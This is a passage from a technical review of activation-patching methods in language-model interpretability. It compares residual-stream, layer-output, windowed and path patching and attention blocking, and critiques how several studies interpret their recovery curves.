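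*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) instead reports the first layer at which recovery passes 0.5. Its tasks include naming a country's capital and forming plurals. On tasks with high recovery, the crossing came at layers 12 to 18 in a base Llama model and 14 to 22 in Mistral. Unlike the peak, this measure can't select an idle layer on a late plateau, because the curve has already crossed 0.5 by then. It locates the point where a state becomes mostly sufficient, which is different from identifying the layer that made it so. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the crossing came at layers 24 to 32, but the best layer for adding a function vector (a vector that makes the model perform a given task) was 11.5 on average.

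### Flat curves

The architecture guarantees the flat recovery curve in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, though the curve can be mistaken for a finding about the model. The paper describes it as consistent with a "highly distributed representation" that preserves enough information for the right prediction throughout the network's 18 layers. Every layer does contain enough information, but the curve doesn't show that the representation is highly distributed, because a model that did all its computation in one layer would produce the same curve.

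A narrower patch in the same study gave a curve that varied across layers. The task was to predict $a \cdot b + c$, with $b$ corrupted, and the researchers replaced only one attention module's output at a single block of the input. At the block containing $b$, recovery exceeded 100% in layers 0 to 4. At the label block, where the model makes its prediction, recovery rose from near zero in early layers to about 100% at layer 17. Unlike the flat curve, this pattern depends on the model and the task.

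*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* treats uniform recovery as impossible, although its own design should have produced it. The study appended either a correct or an incorrect one-token answer to the same question and patched states from the correct run into the incorrect one. The two runs differ only in their last token, so patching that token's state makes the entire stream match the correct run, and recovery must be 1 at every layer.

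This includes the input to the first layer, where the patch replaces the wrong answer's embedding with the right one's. The paper nevertheless argues that a valid patch could not recover the answer there, and cites this as a reason to exclude StableLM-2. The indexing error was a good reason to exclude that model, but the uniform curve was not a sign of that error.

The results the paper kept are harder to explain. Average recovery in LLaMA-2 13B was −0.01 in the middle layers and −0.05 in the late ones, and in Mistral 7B it was 0.21 and 0.16. The standard deviations were close to 1. Under the design as described, recovery should be 1 for every question if the appended token is patched and 0 for every question if any earlier token is patched, so neither case would produce such a spread. The appended answers may sometimes have had more than one token, since the sample answers in the appendix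 are full sentences. Patching one token would then not make the two runs identical.

The paper concludes that no single layer accounts for the model's preference between the two answers, and finds this consistent with processing spread across many layers. It stresses that the result covers only two models and does not rule out a local mechanism. Even this cautious conclusion depends on the patch working, and the values near zero suggest that it did not.

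### What random patches rule out

A common safeguard is to compare a patch with others chosen at random. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, did this on Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer model, with two kinds of multiple-choice questions about rules. One kind was about the force of a rule, such as whether it states an obligation, and the other was about who holds authority. For each pair of prompts, Yoo ran 64 patches at random layers and token types. A chosen layer and token passed only if its mean recovery exceeded the 95th percentile of the random patches by more than 0.05 and the lower end of its 95% confidence interval exceeded the random patches' mean.

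On questions about the force of a rule, patching the final prompt token exceeded the recovery threshold of 0.094 at layers 7 and 8, with recoveries of 0.197 and 0.143. Nothing passed the threshold on the authority questions. Layer 10 also passed when the order of the answers was swapped, but no layer passed when the prompt was reworded. Yoo interprets the result as a prompt-sensitive "late decision or answer readout signal", not a stable mechanism for handling policy.

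The random-patch control is useful because the main analysis has only six pairs per question type, so a recovery of 0.1 might easily be chance. The control shows how large chance recoveries tend to be. But the high recovery near the output recurs on every pair of prompts, so it passes a test for noise however strict the threshold.

In the four-layer example from the previous section, suppose the prompt has 15 tokens and only the changed token and the final one affect the answer. A patch at a random layer and position then recovers about 7% on average. A patch at the final position after layer 4 recovers 100%, although layer 4 adds nothing. Comparing the two correctly shows that this state matters far more than a typical one, but it doesn't measure what layer 4 contributed.

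Patching in a state from an unrelated prompt would not work as a control either. After the last layer, that state would produce the unrelated prompt's output and the clean state would produce the clean output, so the clean patch would show much higher recovery, again regardless of what the last layer did. A control for the structural effect has to hold the carried information fixed and vary only what the layer itself adds.

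The same structural effect raises a question about Yoo's results. If the answer is read from the final prompt token, patching that token after layer 26 must give a recovery of 1 on both kinds of questions, far above any threshold in the study. Yet the paper reports no passing layer near the output. The threshold also looks too low. With 26 layers and five token types, there are 130 places to patch. If recovery at the final token were high in only the last seven layers, more than 5% of those places would score high, and so the 95th percentile would be high as well. Either the sweep left out the last layers, the "final prompt token" was not the readout position, or the patch did not work as intended. Checking for a recovery of 1 after the last layer would have helped distinguish these explanations, which the random patches could not do.

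## What does patching only a layer's own output show?

Patching only a layer's own output tests whether what that layer wrote is enough by itself to move the answer. A layer that writes the same vector in both runs scores zero, so it no longer ranks high just for being near the output. But a low score doesn't prove that a layer is unimportant, because some outputs have an effect only in combination with others. Another correction, which takes less compute, is to reuse the recovery curve and measure how much it rises at each layer.

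### Increments of the recovery curve

The increment at layer $l$ is the difference between two neighboring points on the curve at the final position:

$$\Delta_l = R_{l,T} - R_{l-1,T}$$

If both prompts end in the same token, recovery at that token is 0 before the first layer and 1 after the last, so the increments sum to 1. An idle layer at the end has an increment of 0. When layers don't interact, as in the four-layer example, each layer's increment equals the share of the answer that it adds.

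In a real transformer, an increment measures only how much the answer depends on information that arrives from other positions at layer $l$. If the researcher patches the final position just before the layer, the layer runs on a clean vector there, but its attention still reads corrupted vectors at the other positions. Patching just after the layer copies in its clean output instead. The two patches can give different results only if the attention layer reads something at another position that differs between the prompts. An MLP layer reads only the vector at its own position, so it can't produce an increment by itself.

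For example, suppose a model completes "The capital of France is", and the corrupted prompt replaces "France" with "Italy". Layer 1's attention copies the country to the final position, layer 2's MLP maps the country to its capital, and layer 3 does nothing.

| Layer | Recovery from stream patch | Increment | Recovery from patching its own output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: copies the country | 1 | 1 | 1 |
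| 2: turns country into capital | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3: idle | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The increments correctly give layer 3 no credit, but they also give none to layer 2, which recalls the fact. Patching each layer's own output separates layer 2 from layer 3. (Those scores sum to 2 because the patch at layer 1 works through layer 2.)

This limitation matters when researchers compare patching effects at successive points within a layer. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a jump at layer 27 of Qwen-3B, a model that takes images and text, and patched the stream before the layer, between its attention and MLP parts, and after it. The average effects on the logit margin were 0.067, 0.227 and 0.223. The study attributes a gain of 0.160 to attention and −0.003 to the MLP. The attention gain is informative, since layers 26 and 28 showed nothing comparable. But if the patch replaces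 the whole vector, patching before or after the MLP has the same effect in any model, because the MLP computes its output from that vector alone. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* notes the same equivalence for its own patches. The −0.003 is therefore presumably rounding error and doesn't show that the MLP was inactive.

The number-comparison study in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* uses increments well. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the largest of three numbers and patched the last token after each of layers 18 to 22. Recovery rose from 0.09 to 0.55 at layer 20, an increment of 0.46. An increment can only come from attention, so they were right to examine that layer's attention heads next. They patched the heads' outputs one at a time and identified a head that attends to the largest number.

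The researchers use an unusual recovery score, which compares the logits of the two numbers in the corrupted prompt, because the patch should make the model switch its answer from one to the other. For example, copying states from a prompt with the numbers 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10 makes the model answer "3", because the patch transfers the position of the larger number and not its value. The score uses the same two logits in every run, so recovery must still reach 1 after the last of the 28 layers. The layers after layer 20 therefore account for a net 0.45, almost as much as layer 20 itself, but the sweep stopped at layer 22.

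The choice of metric can also make increments misleading. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. In their GPT-2 medium example, a modest rise in logit difference around layer 17 becomes a jump in probability. A layer may thus show a large increment in probability only because it came after several others that had contributed equally.

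To test whether increments measure contributions, we can compare the curve with the one at the position the information came from. In *Deneb-Vritra*, recovery at the marker tokens on the main prompts rises from below 0.5 after layer 15 to above 0.9 after layer 16. Recovery at the name tokens falls only from 0.90 to 0.56 at the same layer, whereas it would fall to about 0.1 if contributions simply added up. It falls to 0.17 at layer 20. After layer 16, clean markers are nearly sufficient, yet clean names still restore more than half of the gap. The large increment shows when the markers become sufficient, but it doesn't measure how much layer 16 contributes.

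### Replacing one layer's output

In layer-output patching, the researcher lets the corrupted run proceed as usual and replaces only what one attention or MLP layer writes. For an MLP layer, the stream after the layer becomes

$$h_l^{\text{patched}} = h_l^{\text{corrupted}} + (m_l^{\text{clean}} - m_l^{\text{corrupted}})$$

Everything that earlier layers wrote stays corrupted. If the layer's output is the same on both prompts, the term in brackets is zero and so is the score. This happens when the layer writes nothing or does the same work on both prompts, such as raising the logits of all names.

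Patching only a layer's own output excludes the information that the layer leaves unchanged in the stream, but the layer's output can still depend on an answer that was already there. If an MLP layer near the end reads "Paris" from the stream and writes it again more strongly, its clean output contains "Paris" and can score well. The layer contributes to the final logits, but it didn't compute the answer.

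Layer-output patching can also favor early layers. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP outputs at the last token of the subject in GPT-2 XL and found large effects in the first three layers. They attribute these effects to the first MLP layer, which strongly affects GPT-2's output regardless of the task, and don't treat them as a finding about factual recall.

### Both methods on one model and task

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, used both kinds of patching to study how a model chooses between what it remembers and what the prompt says. A typical prompt states that the capital of France is London, tells the model either to ignore the context or to listen only to it, and asks for the capital of France. The right answer is "Paris" under one instruction and "London" under the other. They fine-tuned the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on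 this task and compared prompts that differed in one of three ways:

- the instruction
- the country in the question, which changes the answer the model has to remember
- the capital stated in the context, which changes the answer it has to copy

The main experiments patched only the attention outputs at the last token. There are $2^{32}$ possible sets of layers to patch, so the researchers searched for a sufficient set step by step. To see how probable each answer was at each layer, they used Patchscope, which has the model itself translate an intermediate state into a token. In the steps below, the clean run is the one that supplies the outputs.

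1. Patch all attention outputs from the first layer up to some upper limit, and raise that limit until the clean answer has a probability of at least 0.88 at some layer.
2. Raise the lower limit as far as possible without losing that result.
3. If the final output still doesn't favor the clean answer by at least 0.3, add later layers where its probability changes sharply.

An appendix reports stream patching on the same comparisons:

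| What differs | Stream patching | Patching attention outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The switch is complete after layer 16 | Layers 12 to 16 are enough |
| Remembered answer | Arrives mainly after layer 18, fully after layer 24 | Layers 13 to 18 bring it in, and layer 24 would otherwise suppress it |
| Answer in the context | Arrives mainly between layers 24 and 28 | Layers after 23 can be enough, but layer 24 is essential |

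Minder and colleagues conclude that stream patching reveals only "the latest layer at which the intervention is successful". The wording is slightly misleading, since a patch at the last token must also succeed after the final layer. The curve really shows the last layer whose contribution the switch needs. It doesn't show that the instruction started to arrive several layers earlier. (The appendix says that layers 13 to 16 bring it in, while the main text says 12 to 16.)

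The search procedure helps explain why, because Step 1 is residual stream patching in another form. Both prompts end in the same token, so the last position starts with the same embedding. If all of its attention outputs are clean up to layer $l$, the MLP inputs up to that layer are clean too, and the stream after layer $l$ exactly matches the clean run. Raising the upper limit therefore finds the layer by which enough information has arrived. Step 2 then removes the early layers that made no difference, which stream patching can't do because it always copies their contributions too.

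Increments can show where the information starts to arrive only if the curve rises gradually. If the switch needs several layers together, the whole increment may appear at the last one. In the remembered-answer comparison, patching layers 15 and 16 alone did not make the clean answer likely at any layer.

Layer 24 shows another limitation of increments. With the earlier attention outputs patched in, the remembered answer becomes likely between layers 17 and 23, and then layer 24 suppresses it. Replacing layer 24's output with its clean version prevents the suppression. A stream patch after layer 24 does too, so recovery rises there, as it would if layer 24 had supplied the answer. The researchers could tell that layer 24 suppressed the answer rather than supplied it because they also tracked the answer's probability at intermediate layers. Without those readings, a successful patch of layer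 24's own output would have been ambiguous too.

They also tested whether MLP layers at the last token matter for the remembered answer. Patching seven attention outputs gave the clean answer a probability of 86% at layer 27, while patching all the MLP outputs gave at most 54%. They infer that these MLP layers have only limited direct involvement. But the comparison favors attention, because clean attention outputs also change what later MLP layers compute. Patching all the attention outputs therefore reproduces the clean run at that position, while patching all the MLP outputs leaves the corrupted attention outputs in place. The probability still reached 54% with those corrupted outputs present, which suggests that the MLP layers contribute a good deal to the answer.

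Layers 12 to 16 are one of several sets the researchers found sufficient, so they aren't a complete list of the layers involved. Another experiment also suggests that the instruction has arrived by layer 16. The researchers removed the instruction from the prompt and set a single direction in the layer 16 stream by hand. The model then answered correctly in both modes for 83% of questions, compared with 95% with the written instruction.

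### Outputs that only work together

Patching a single layer's output can score near zero because the layer is irrelevant or because the rest of the corrupted run prevents its output from having an effect. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, components A and B feed into C, which needs both inputs in the AND case and either one in the OR case. The table gives the share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs that each patch closes.

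| Case | Patched output | Clean output into corrupted run | Corrupted output into clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | A or B alone | 0 | 1 |
| AND | C | 1 | 1 |
| OR | A or B alone | 1 | 0 |
| OR | C | 1 | 1 |

In a transformer, an attention head that depends on an earlier head can behave like the AND case, and heads that back each other up like the OR case. (The paper's last line on the OR case says "denoising" where it means noising.)

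Even patching in both directions can miss a component when the two cases are combined. Suppose the answer requires A and either B or a backup, D. Restoring B in the corrupted run has no effect because A is still missing, and corrupting B in the clean run has no effect because D still works. B scores zero in both directions even though it is part of the mechanism, and only patching several components at once can reveal it.

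*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* reports a case of the AND problem at layer 14, where attention heads bring earlier numbers to a later number's position. A single head's clean output had almost no effect in a corrupted stream, so the researchers restored the layer 13 stream at the same position together with each head, and used the stream patch alone as the baseline. The difference from that baseline is in effect the increment from one head.

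The two-number version of the task shows how much a second clean input can matter. The researchers changed the first number, patched at the second number's position, and counted how often the model switched to the intended answer. Patching one direction in a head's output succeeded on 46% of prompts. Patching one direction in the layer 13 stream never succeeded, and neither did patching that whole stream. Patching both directions together succeeded on 67.5%. A sweep of single patches would have given the layer 13 direction a score of zero, although it added more than 20 percentage points when combined with the head's direction.

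The small effects of Rana's single-layer attention patches are ambiguous for the same reason.

### Windows of adjacent layers

When patching single layers has only weak effects, researchers often patch the outputs of several neighboring layers together, sliding this window through the network one layer at a time. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* used windows of ten layers. The window itself accounts for some of the peak's width. If only layer 15 matters, every window that includes it will score high, so a ten-layer window produces a plateau ten positions wide.

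Zhang and Nanda separated this smoothing from real joint effects by comparing the effect of patching each window with the sum of the effects of patching its layers individually. They ran GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, added noise to the subject and patched MLP outputs at the subject's last token. The peak effect from joint patching was 1.40 times the peak of the summed effects for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Patching single layers produced only a weak peak at layer 15. Patching windows therefore makes recall look more concentrated in the middle layers than patching single layers does.

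One possible explanation is that patching neighboring layers together stops corrupted information from passing through the window. Another is that the layers jointly perform a step that none can do alone, as in the AND case. Only the second would be a finding about how the model divides its work.

Measuring probability may also account for part of the ratio. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 1% and each of two layers independently adds 1 to its logit. Patching either layer raises the probability by about 1.7 points, while patching both raises it by about 5.9, roughly 1.8 times the sum of the two separate gains, even though the layers don't interact. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and Nanda report that windows typically raised the peak by at least 20% across the metrics and types of corruption they tried, including logit difference.

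The type of corruption matters even more than the window size. With windows of five layers, adding noise to the subject produced a clear peak around layer 16, but swapping in a different subject produced hardly any. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. The authors suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing, though they don't call the noise results illusory. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, however, swapping numbers gave peaks up to four times sharper than noise did.

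Wider windows also reintroduce the original bias. At the final position, the attention and MLP outputs from the first layer through layer $l$ add up to the clean stream after layer $l$, so patching a window that covers all of them is the same as patching the residual stream after layer $l$. A wide window near the output can score high because it includes the earlier layers that produced the answer. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using windows only when the individual effects are small, and they interpret a window's score as the joint effect of its layers.

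Some studies patch whole states, instead of layer outputs, over a window of layers. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) replaces the states of selected tokens at two or four consecutive layers in a single run, to test whether its findings hold when information is spread over neighboring layers. It cautions that a larger effect doesn't mean that every layer in the window performs the same operation. At the final position, patching the full residual stream over a window has the same effect as patching it only at the window's last layer, because that patch overwrites the earlier ones and no later token can attend to them. At an earlier position, patching the whole window can have a different effect, since later tokens can attend to the clean state at each layer in the window.

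## What does path patching separate that ordinary patching cannot?

Path patching separates a layer's direct effect on the answer from its effect through later layers. Patching a layer's whole output mixes the two, because every later layer responds to the patched value. In path patching, the researcher sends the patched value only along chosen connections and holds the rest of the network at its original values. This can also identify which later component uses the layer's output.

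### Total, direct and indirect effects

The terms "total effect", "direct effect" and "indirect effect" come from research on causation. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrates them with a birth-control pill that may cause blood clots but also prevents pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of clots. The total effect is the change in risk when women take the pill and everything else, including the number of pregnancies, responds as usual. The direct effect is the change in risk when women take the pill but the number of pregnancies stays as it was without the pill. The indirect effect is the change in risk that comes only from having fewer pregnancies.

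Suppose a researcher changes $X$ from $x^*$ to $x$, and $Z$ stands for everything between $X$ and the output $Y$. Then

$$\text{total effect} = Y_x - Y_{x^*}$$

$$\text{direct effect} = Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}} - Y_{x^*}$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = Y_{x^*,\,Z_x} - Y_{x^*}$$

The term $Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}$ is the output when $X$ has its new value but $Z$ keeps the value it had before the change. For the indirect effect, $Z$ changes as if $X$ had changed, while $X$ stays the same.

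In a language model, $X$ can be one layer's output, with $x^*$ its corrupted value and $x$ its clean one. Patching that output measures the total effect. To measure the direct effect, the researcher must also keep every later layer at its corrupted output. Pearl notes that such measurements are rarely possible in people, because they require observing the same person with and without the treatment. With a language model, the researcher can run the same prompt with and without the patch.

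Direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear systems, but not in general. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the treatment works only in combination with aspirin. The direct effect of the treatment is zero because the treatment does nothing without aspirin, and the indirect effect is zero because aspirin does nothing alone. Yet the total effect is a full recovery. This is the AND case from the previous section, and it again helps to measure in the other direction too. Taking the aspirin away from a treated patient undoes the whole recovery. Pearl proves that the total effect always equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, which here gives 0 − (−1) = 1.

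Path-specific effects generalize direct and indirect effects. The researcher picks a set of connections, lets the change pass through them, and keeps every other connection at the value it had before the change. The set contains only the direct connection for a direct effect and only the routes through $Z$ for an indirect effect.

### One model, four scores

Suppose that in a four-layer model, layer 2 reads the changed token and, in the clean run only, adds 6 to the clean answer's score at the final position. Layer 3 reads the stream at the final position and adds a third of the score already there, so it adds 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Layers 1 and 4 add nothing. The clean score is 8 and the corrupted score is 0.

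| Layer | Recovery from stream patch | Increment | Recovery from patching its own output | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100 | 100% | 75% |
| 3 | 100% | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 100% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Patching layer 2's output adds 6 and causes layer 3 to add 2, so recovery is 100%. To measure the direct effect, the researcher patches layer 2's output again but holds layer 3 at its corrupted output of 0. Recovery is then 6 out of 8, or 75%.

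As in the earlier examples, the stream patch gives the idle layer 4 a perfect score, and the increments give layer 3 no credit because it reads only the final position. The scores from patching each layer's own output sum to 125% because they count layer 3's contribution twice, once in layer 2's score and once in its own.

Each layer's direct effect measures how much of the answer that layer writes into the final stream. These effects sum to 100% because the final stream is the sum of what the layers wrote. This holds in real transformers too, even when layers interact, provided that the prompts end in the same token and the researcher uses the logit difference and holds the final normalisation fixed.

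A layer's direct effect still doesn't show where its contribution came from. Layer 3 has a direct effect of 25%, but it only amplifies what layer 2 wrote and would add nothing without that input. The path from layer 2 through layer 3 to the output also has an effect of 25%, which accounts for everything layer 3 adds.

### Patching from a sender to a receiver

Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) to work out how GPT-2 small completes sentences of the John and Mary type. They studied attention heads, which work in parallel inside an attention layer and add their outputs together. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting both from 0.

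The method tests the connection from one sender head to one or more receivers. A receiver can be the final stream, from which the model computes its logits, or one of the three inputs of a later head: its query, which determines what the head looks for, its keys, which determine what it finds, or its values, which determine what it copies. The original prompt is an ordinary sentence of this type. The new prompt has three unrelated names in place of the original ones, so no name repeats and there is no single right answer. The steps are:

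1. Run the model on both prompts and store all activations.
2. Set up another run on the original prompt, with the sender's output replaced by its value from the new prompt and every other head frozen at its original output.
3. Carry out this run, letting the MLP layers and normalisation recompute.
4. Record the value that each receiver would have in this run.
5. Run the original prompt once more with the receivers set to those recorded values, let everything after them respond as usual, and measure the logit difference.

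The procedure takes four forward passes, two of them in step 1. Freezing the other heads in step 2 blocks any route from the sender to the receiver through a third head. If the logit difference falls sharply in step 5, the model depends on that connection. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

### Which heads move the information, and which write the answer

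For Nanda's pair of prompts, patching the residual stream showed information moving to the final position around layers 7 and 8. Wang and colleagues started from the logits and worked backward, using the heads they found at each step as the receivers for the next.

| Receiver | Heads that affect it most | Where these heads write | Their role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final position | Copy a name into the answer |
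| Queries of 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final position | Turn attention away from the repeated name |
| Values of 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 0.1, 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 | Second mention of the name | Detect the repetition |
| Keys of 5.5, 6.9 | 2.2, 4.11 | Token after the first mention | Record which token came before |

The first search also found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that lower the right answer's logit.

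The heads in layers 7 and 8 move the information that stream patching detected, but it is mostly the heads in layers 9 and 10 that write the answer. Both groups write at the final position, and corrupting either group's output would damage the answer. Path patching separates them because the later heads act directly on the logits, while the earlier heads act through the later heads' queries.

The circuit also explains why the stream patches point to layers 7 and 8 rather than the layers that write the answer. Nanda's two prompts differ only in who gives the bag, so once the final position holds information about which name to avoid, the heads in layers 9 and 10 can copy the other name from tokens that are identical in both runs. These heads use no other information from the changed token, so they should produce almost no increment, just as layer 3 produced none in the four-layer example.

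*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) reports a similar sweep on GPT-2 small, using prompt pairs in which the names differ but their order stays the same. The final position became active only by layers 10 and 11, measured at each layer's input. This also fits the circuit, because the clean and corrupted answers are different names. The name itself therefore has to reach the final position, and heads 9.6 and 9.9 bring it there just before layer 10. Patching the output of head 9.9 alone gave a recovery of 1.02. The two stream maps show information reaching the final position at different layers because they track different information.

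The stream patches left open where GPT-2 small detects the repeated name. Path patching suggests that this happens at the second mention, since heads 0.1, 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9 work there. To find out what the model then sends, Wang and colleagues patched the whole outputs of the four heads in layers 7 and 8, using prompts with altered names or name positions. The resulting logit difference was close to

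$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the heads carry the original information about where the repeated name first occurred and −1 if that information is inverted. $S_{\text{tok}}$ works the same way for the identity of the name, with 0 for an unrelated name. GPT-2 small therefore sends both, but the position of the first mention matters more than twice as much as the name.

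The full circuit has 26 heads, some of which matter only when others are missing. Replacing each head outside the circuit with its average output preserves 87% of the original logit difference.

### Off-by-one addition

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, worked backward in the same way through Gemma-2 9B. Every sum in their prompts is one too high, as in "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", and the prompts end with "3+3=", which the model should continue with "7". They replaced activations with those from a prompt of ordinary sums and measured how far this shifted the model's preference from 7 toward 6. A score of −100% means the model favors 6 as strongly as it does after ordinary sums.

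Patching heads directly to the logits identified ten heads with an effect of more than 2%, which fall into two groups. The heads in the first group are all in the last two layers and attend mainly to the current token and the start-of-text token. Those in the second attend from the last equals sign to the answers in the earlier sums. The strongest of these, head 39.7, had an effect of −27%.

Ye and colleagues then used the values of the last-layer heads as receivers and found that the second group writes to them as well. At least part of what the last two layers contribute is therefore passed on from earlier heads, like layer 3's contribution in the four-layer example. Without this step, both groups would have looked like independent sources of the answer. Ye and colleagues suggest that the last-layer heads consolidate information from several sources.

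The next step used the second group's values as receivers and identified heads that act at the answers in the earlier sums and attend to the equals sign just before each answer. In the proposed explanation, these heads detect that the given answer differs from the expected one, and the second group carries the resulting "+1" to the new sum.

Replacing the outputs of six heads from the second group with their outputs on the ordinary prompt cut accuracy on off-by-one addition from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six random heads had little effect. This is good evidence that the six heads are necessary for the task, though it doesn't test every connection in the proposed circuit.

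The search has two weaknesses. It excluded three heads whose direct effects, between 1% and 2%, fell below the cutoff, but later tests showed that these heads contribute meaningfully to the "+1". Ye and colleagues also ran the search on prompts with four example sums, where the model was right only 33% of the time, but used 16 examples for the later tests.

### Testing a whole set of paths

The sender-receiver method tests one link at a time. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalized it to any set of complete paths from the input to the output. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that both add their outputs to a residual stream:

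$$G(x) = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path through the network. Giving each appearance its own label produces

$$G(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

Here $x_0$ skips both layers, $x_1$ passes only through $f_0$, $x_2$ only through $f_1$, and $x_3$ through both. To test whether $f_1$ uses the output of $f_0$, the researcher sets $x_3$ to the other prompt and leaves the other inputs unchanged. The network then computes $f_0$ twice, once on $x_1$ and once on $x_3$. In general, the method copies every shared part of the network until each path has its own input.

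A hypothesis is then a list of paths thought to matter. The researcher feeds the original text to those paths and a different text to all the others. If the list is complete, the output should not change. The score is the share of the possible change that does not occur, so 100% means the different text had no effect on the output.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test a well-known explanation of how models repeat text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 predicts "athan". In this explanation, a head in an early layer records at each token which token came before it. An "induction head" in a later layer then finds a token that followed the current one earlier in the text and copies it. They tested the explanation on two induction heads in a small model with two attention layers and no MLP layers, trained on web text. They measured the change in the model's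 prediction loss on a scale where 0% means that a hypothesis does no better than treating every path through the two heads as unimportant.

The standard explanation of what the two heads read scored 28.2%. Adding paths through other first-layer heads that mostly re-encode the current token raised the score to 48.6%. It rose to 55.2% when the explanation also let the heads match a run of up to three tokens, and to 73.5% when it let one of them repeat earlier tokens regardless of context. Patching the two heads' outputs would have shown that the heads matter, but not that the standard explanation leaves out most of their effect.

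A high score means the listed paths are sufficient, but the list may not be complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a result decided by a majority vote of identical components. Any list that contains a majority of them scores perfectly, even if it omits others that also contribute to the vote.

### Freezing MLP layers

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* used a path intervention to study factual recall before path patching had a name. Restoring a clean state at the last subject token could help because the state already contains the fact, or because later MLP layers at that token use the state to look the fact up. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers restored the state but held that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. The clean state could then affect the answer only through paths that avoid those MLP layers.

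States from the lowest layers lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention outputs at the same token produced no similar pattern. The paper concludes that MLP layers in the middle of GPT-2 XL are essential for recalling a fact. The freezing experiment is stronger evidence than the recovery curve because it separates states that already hold a usable result from states that later MLP layers still need to process. However, the result at high layers is partly guaranteed, since fewer MLP layers remain to be frozen there, so the informative finding is the depth at which freezing stops mattering.

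*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) repeated the experiment on GPT-J. Restoring the earliest attention outputs at the last subject token had a strong effect in that model, but the freezing experiment suggested that attention there is not an important step in recalling facts. The paper attributes the strong effect to these attention layers recognizing names made up of several tokens.

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar mismatch in newer models. In GPT and LLaMA models, restoring and freezing both pointed to early MLP layers. In Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs had large effects, mostly in the fourth layer, but freezing them changed little. Choe and colleagues conclude that freezing doesn't suppress attention enough. They then set the attention outputs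 to zero over five layers at a time, and the results supported an important role for early attention.

Another explanation is that the two experiments test different things. An MLP layer computes its output from the restored state alone, while an attention layer at the last subject token also draws on the earlier subject tokens, which are still noisy. Restoring the last token therefore can't fully repair that attention layer's output, and freezing an output that restoration has hardly changed makes little difference. Attention could do essential work in the clean run and still appear unimportant in this test. The test detects the role of MLP layers better than that of attention, which weakens the comparison between them in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

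### Blocking attention between positions

Researchers can also cut the connection between two positions. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) does this by setting one position's attention score for another to minus infinity before the model turns scores into weights. No information can then move from the second position to the first at that layer. This cuts every path that uses the connection and leaves all others open.

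They used about 1,200 factual prompts for each of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the models complete with "Apple". For each layer, they blocked attention from the final position to certain tokens across a window of surrounding layers (nine in GPT-2 XL, five in GPT-J). Blocking attention to the subject tokens in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers. The final position therefore seems to receive information about the relation first and the subject later.

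Geva and colleagues contrast blocking attention, which shows where information moves, with restoring states, which shows where it is. Blocking also avoids the bias toward late layers at the final position. If the needed information has already reached that position, blocking attention to the subject in the last few layers doesn't change the prediction, whereas patching the residual stream after those layers fully restores it.

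Blocking attention in a window of layers doesn't stop information that reached the final position earlier, arrives there later, or travels through another token. It also shifts attention weight to the remaining tokens, which may cause part of any drop in probability.

*Deneb-Vritra* used blocking and stream patching on the same 28-layer model, which chooses between options that each have a name, a description and a marker token. When the researchers moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, a fine-tuned version of the model followed the name on 66.9% of 320 prompts. Preventing each marker from reading its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 cut this to 16.2% while barely changing accuracy with the original names. Blocking the markers from reading the question, the other options or the text had no effect. Stream patching had shown when the markers become sufficient, and blocking shows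 which tokens they need to read for the model to use the name as a shortcut.

A version of the model trained with randomized names mostly ignored misplaced names. When the researchers blocked the markers from reading the descriptions, it again followed the names on 56–58% of prompts. This version still reads the names, but the descriptions usually outweigh them.

### Scoring only the direct path favors late layers

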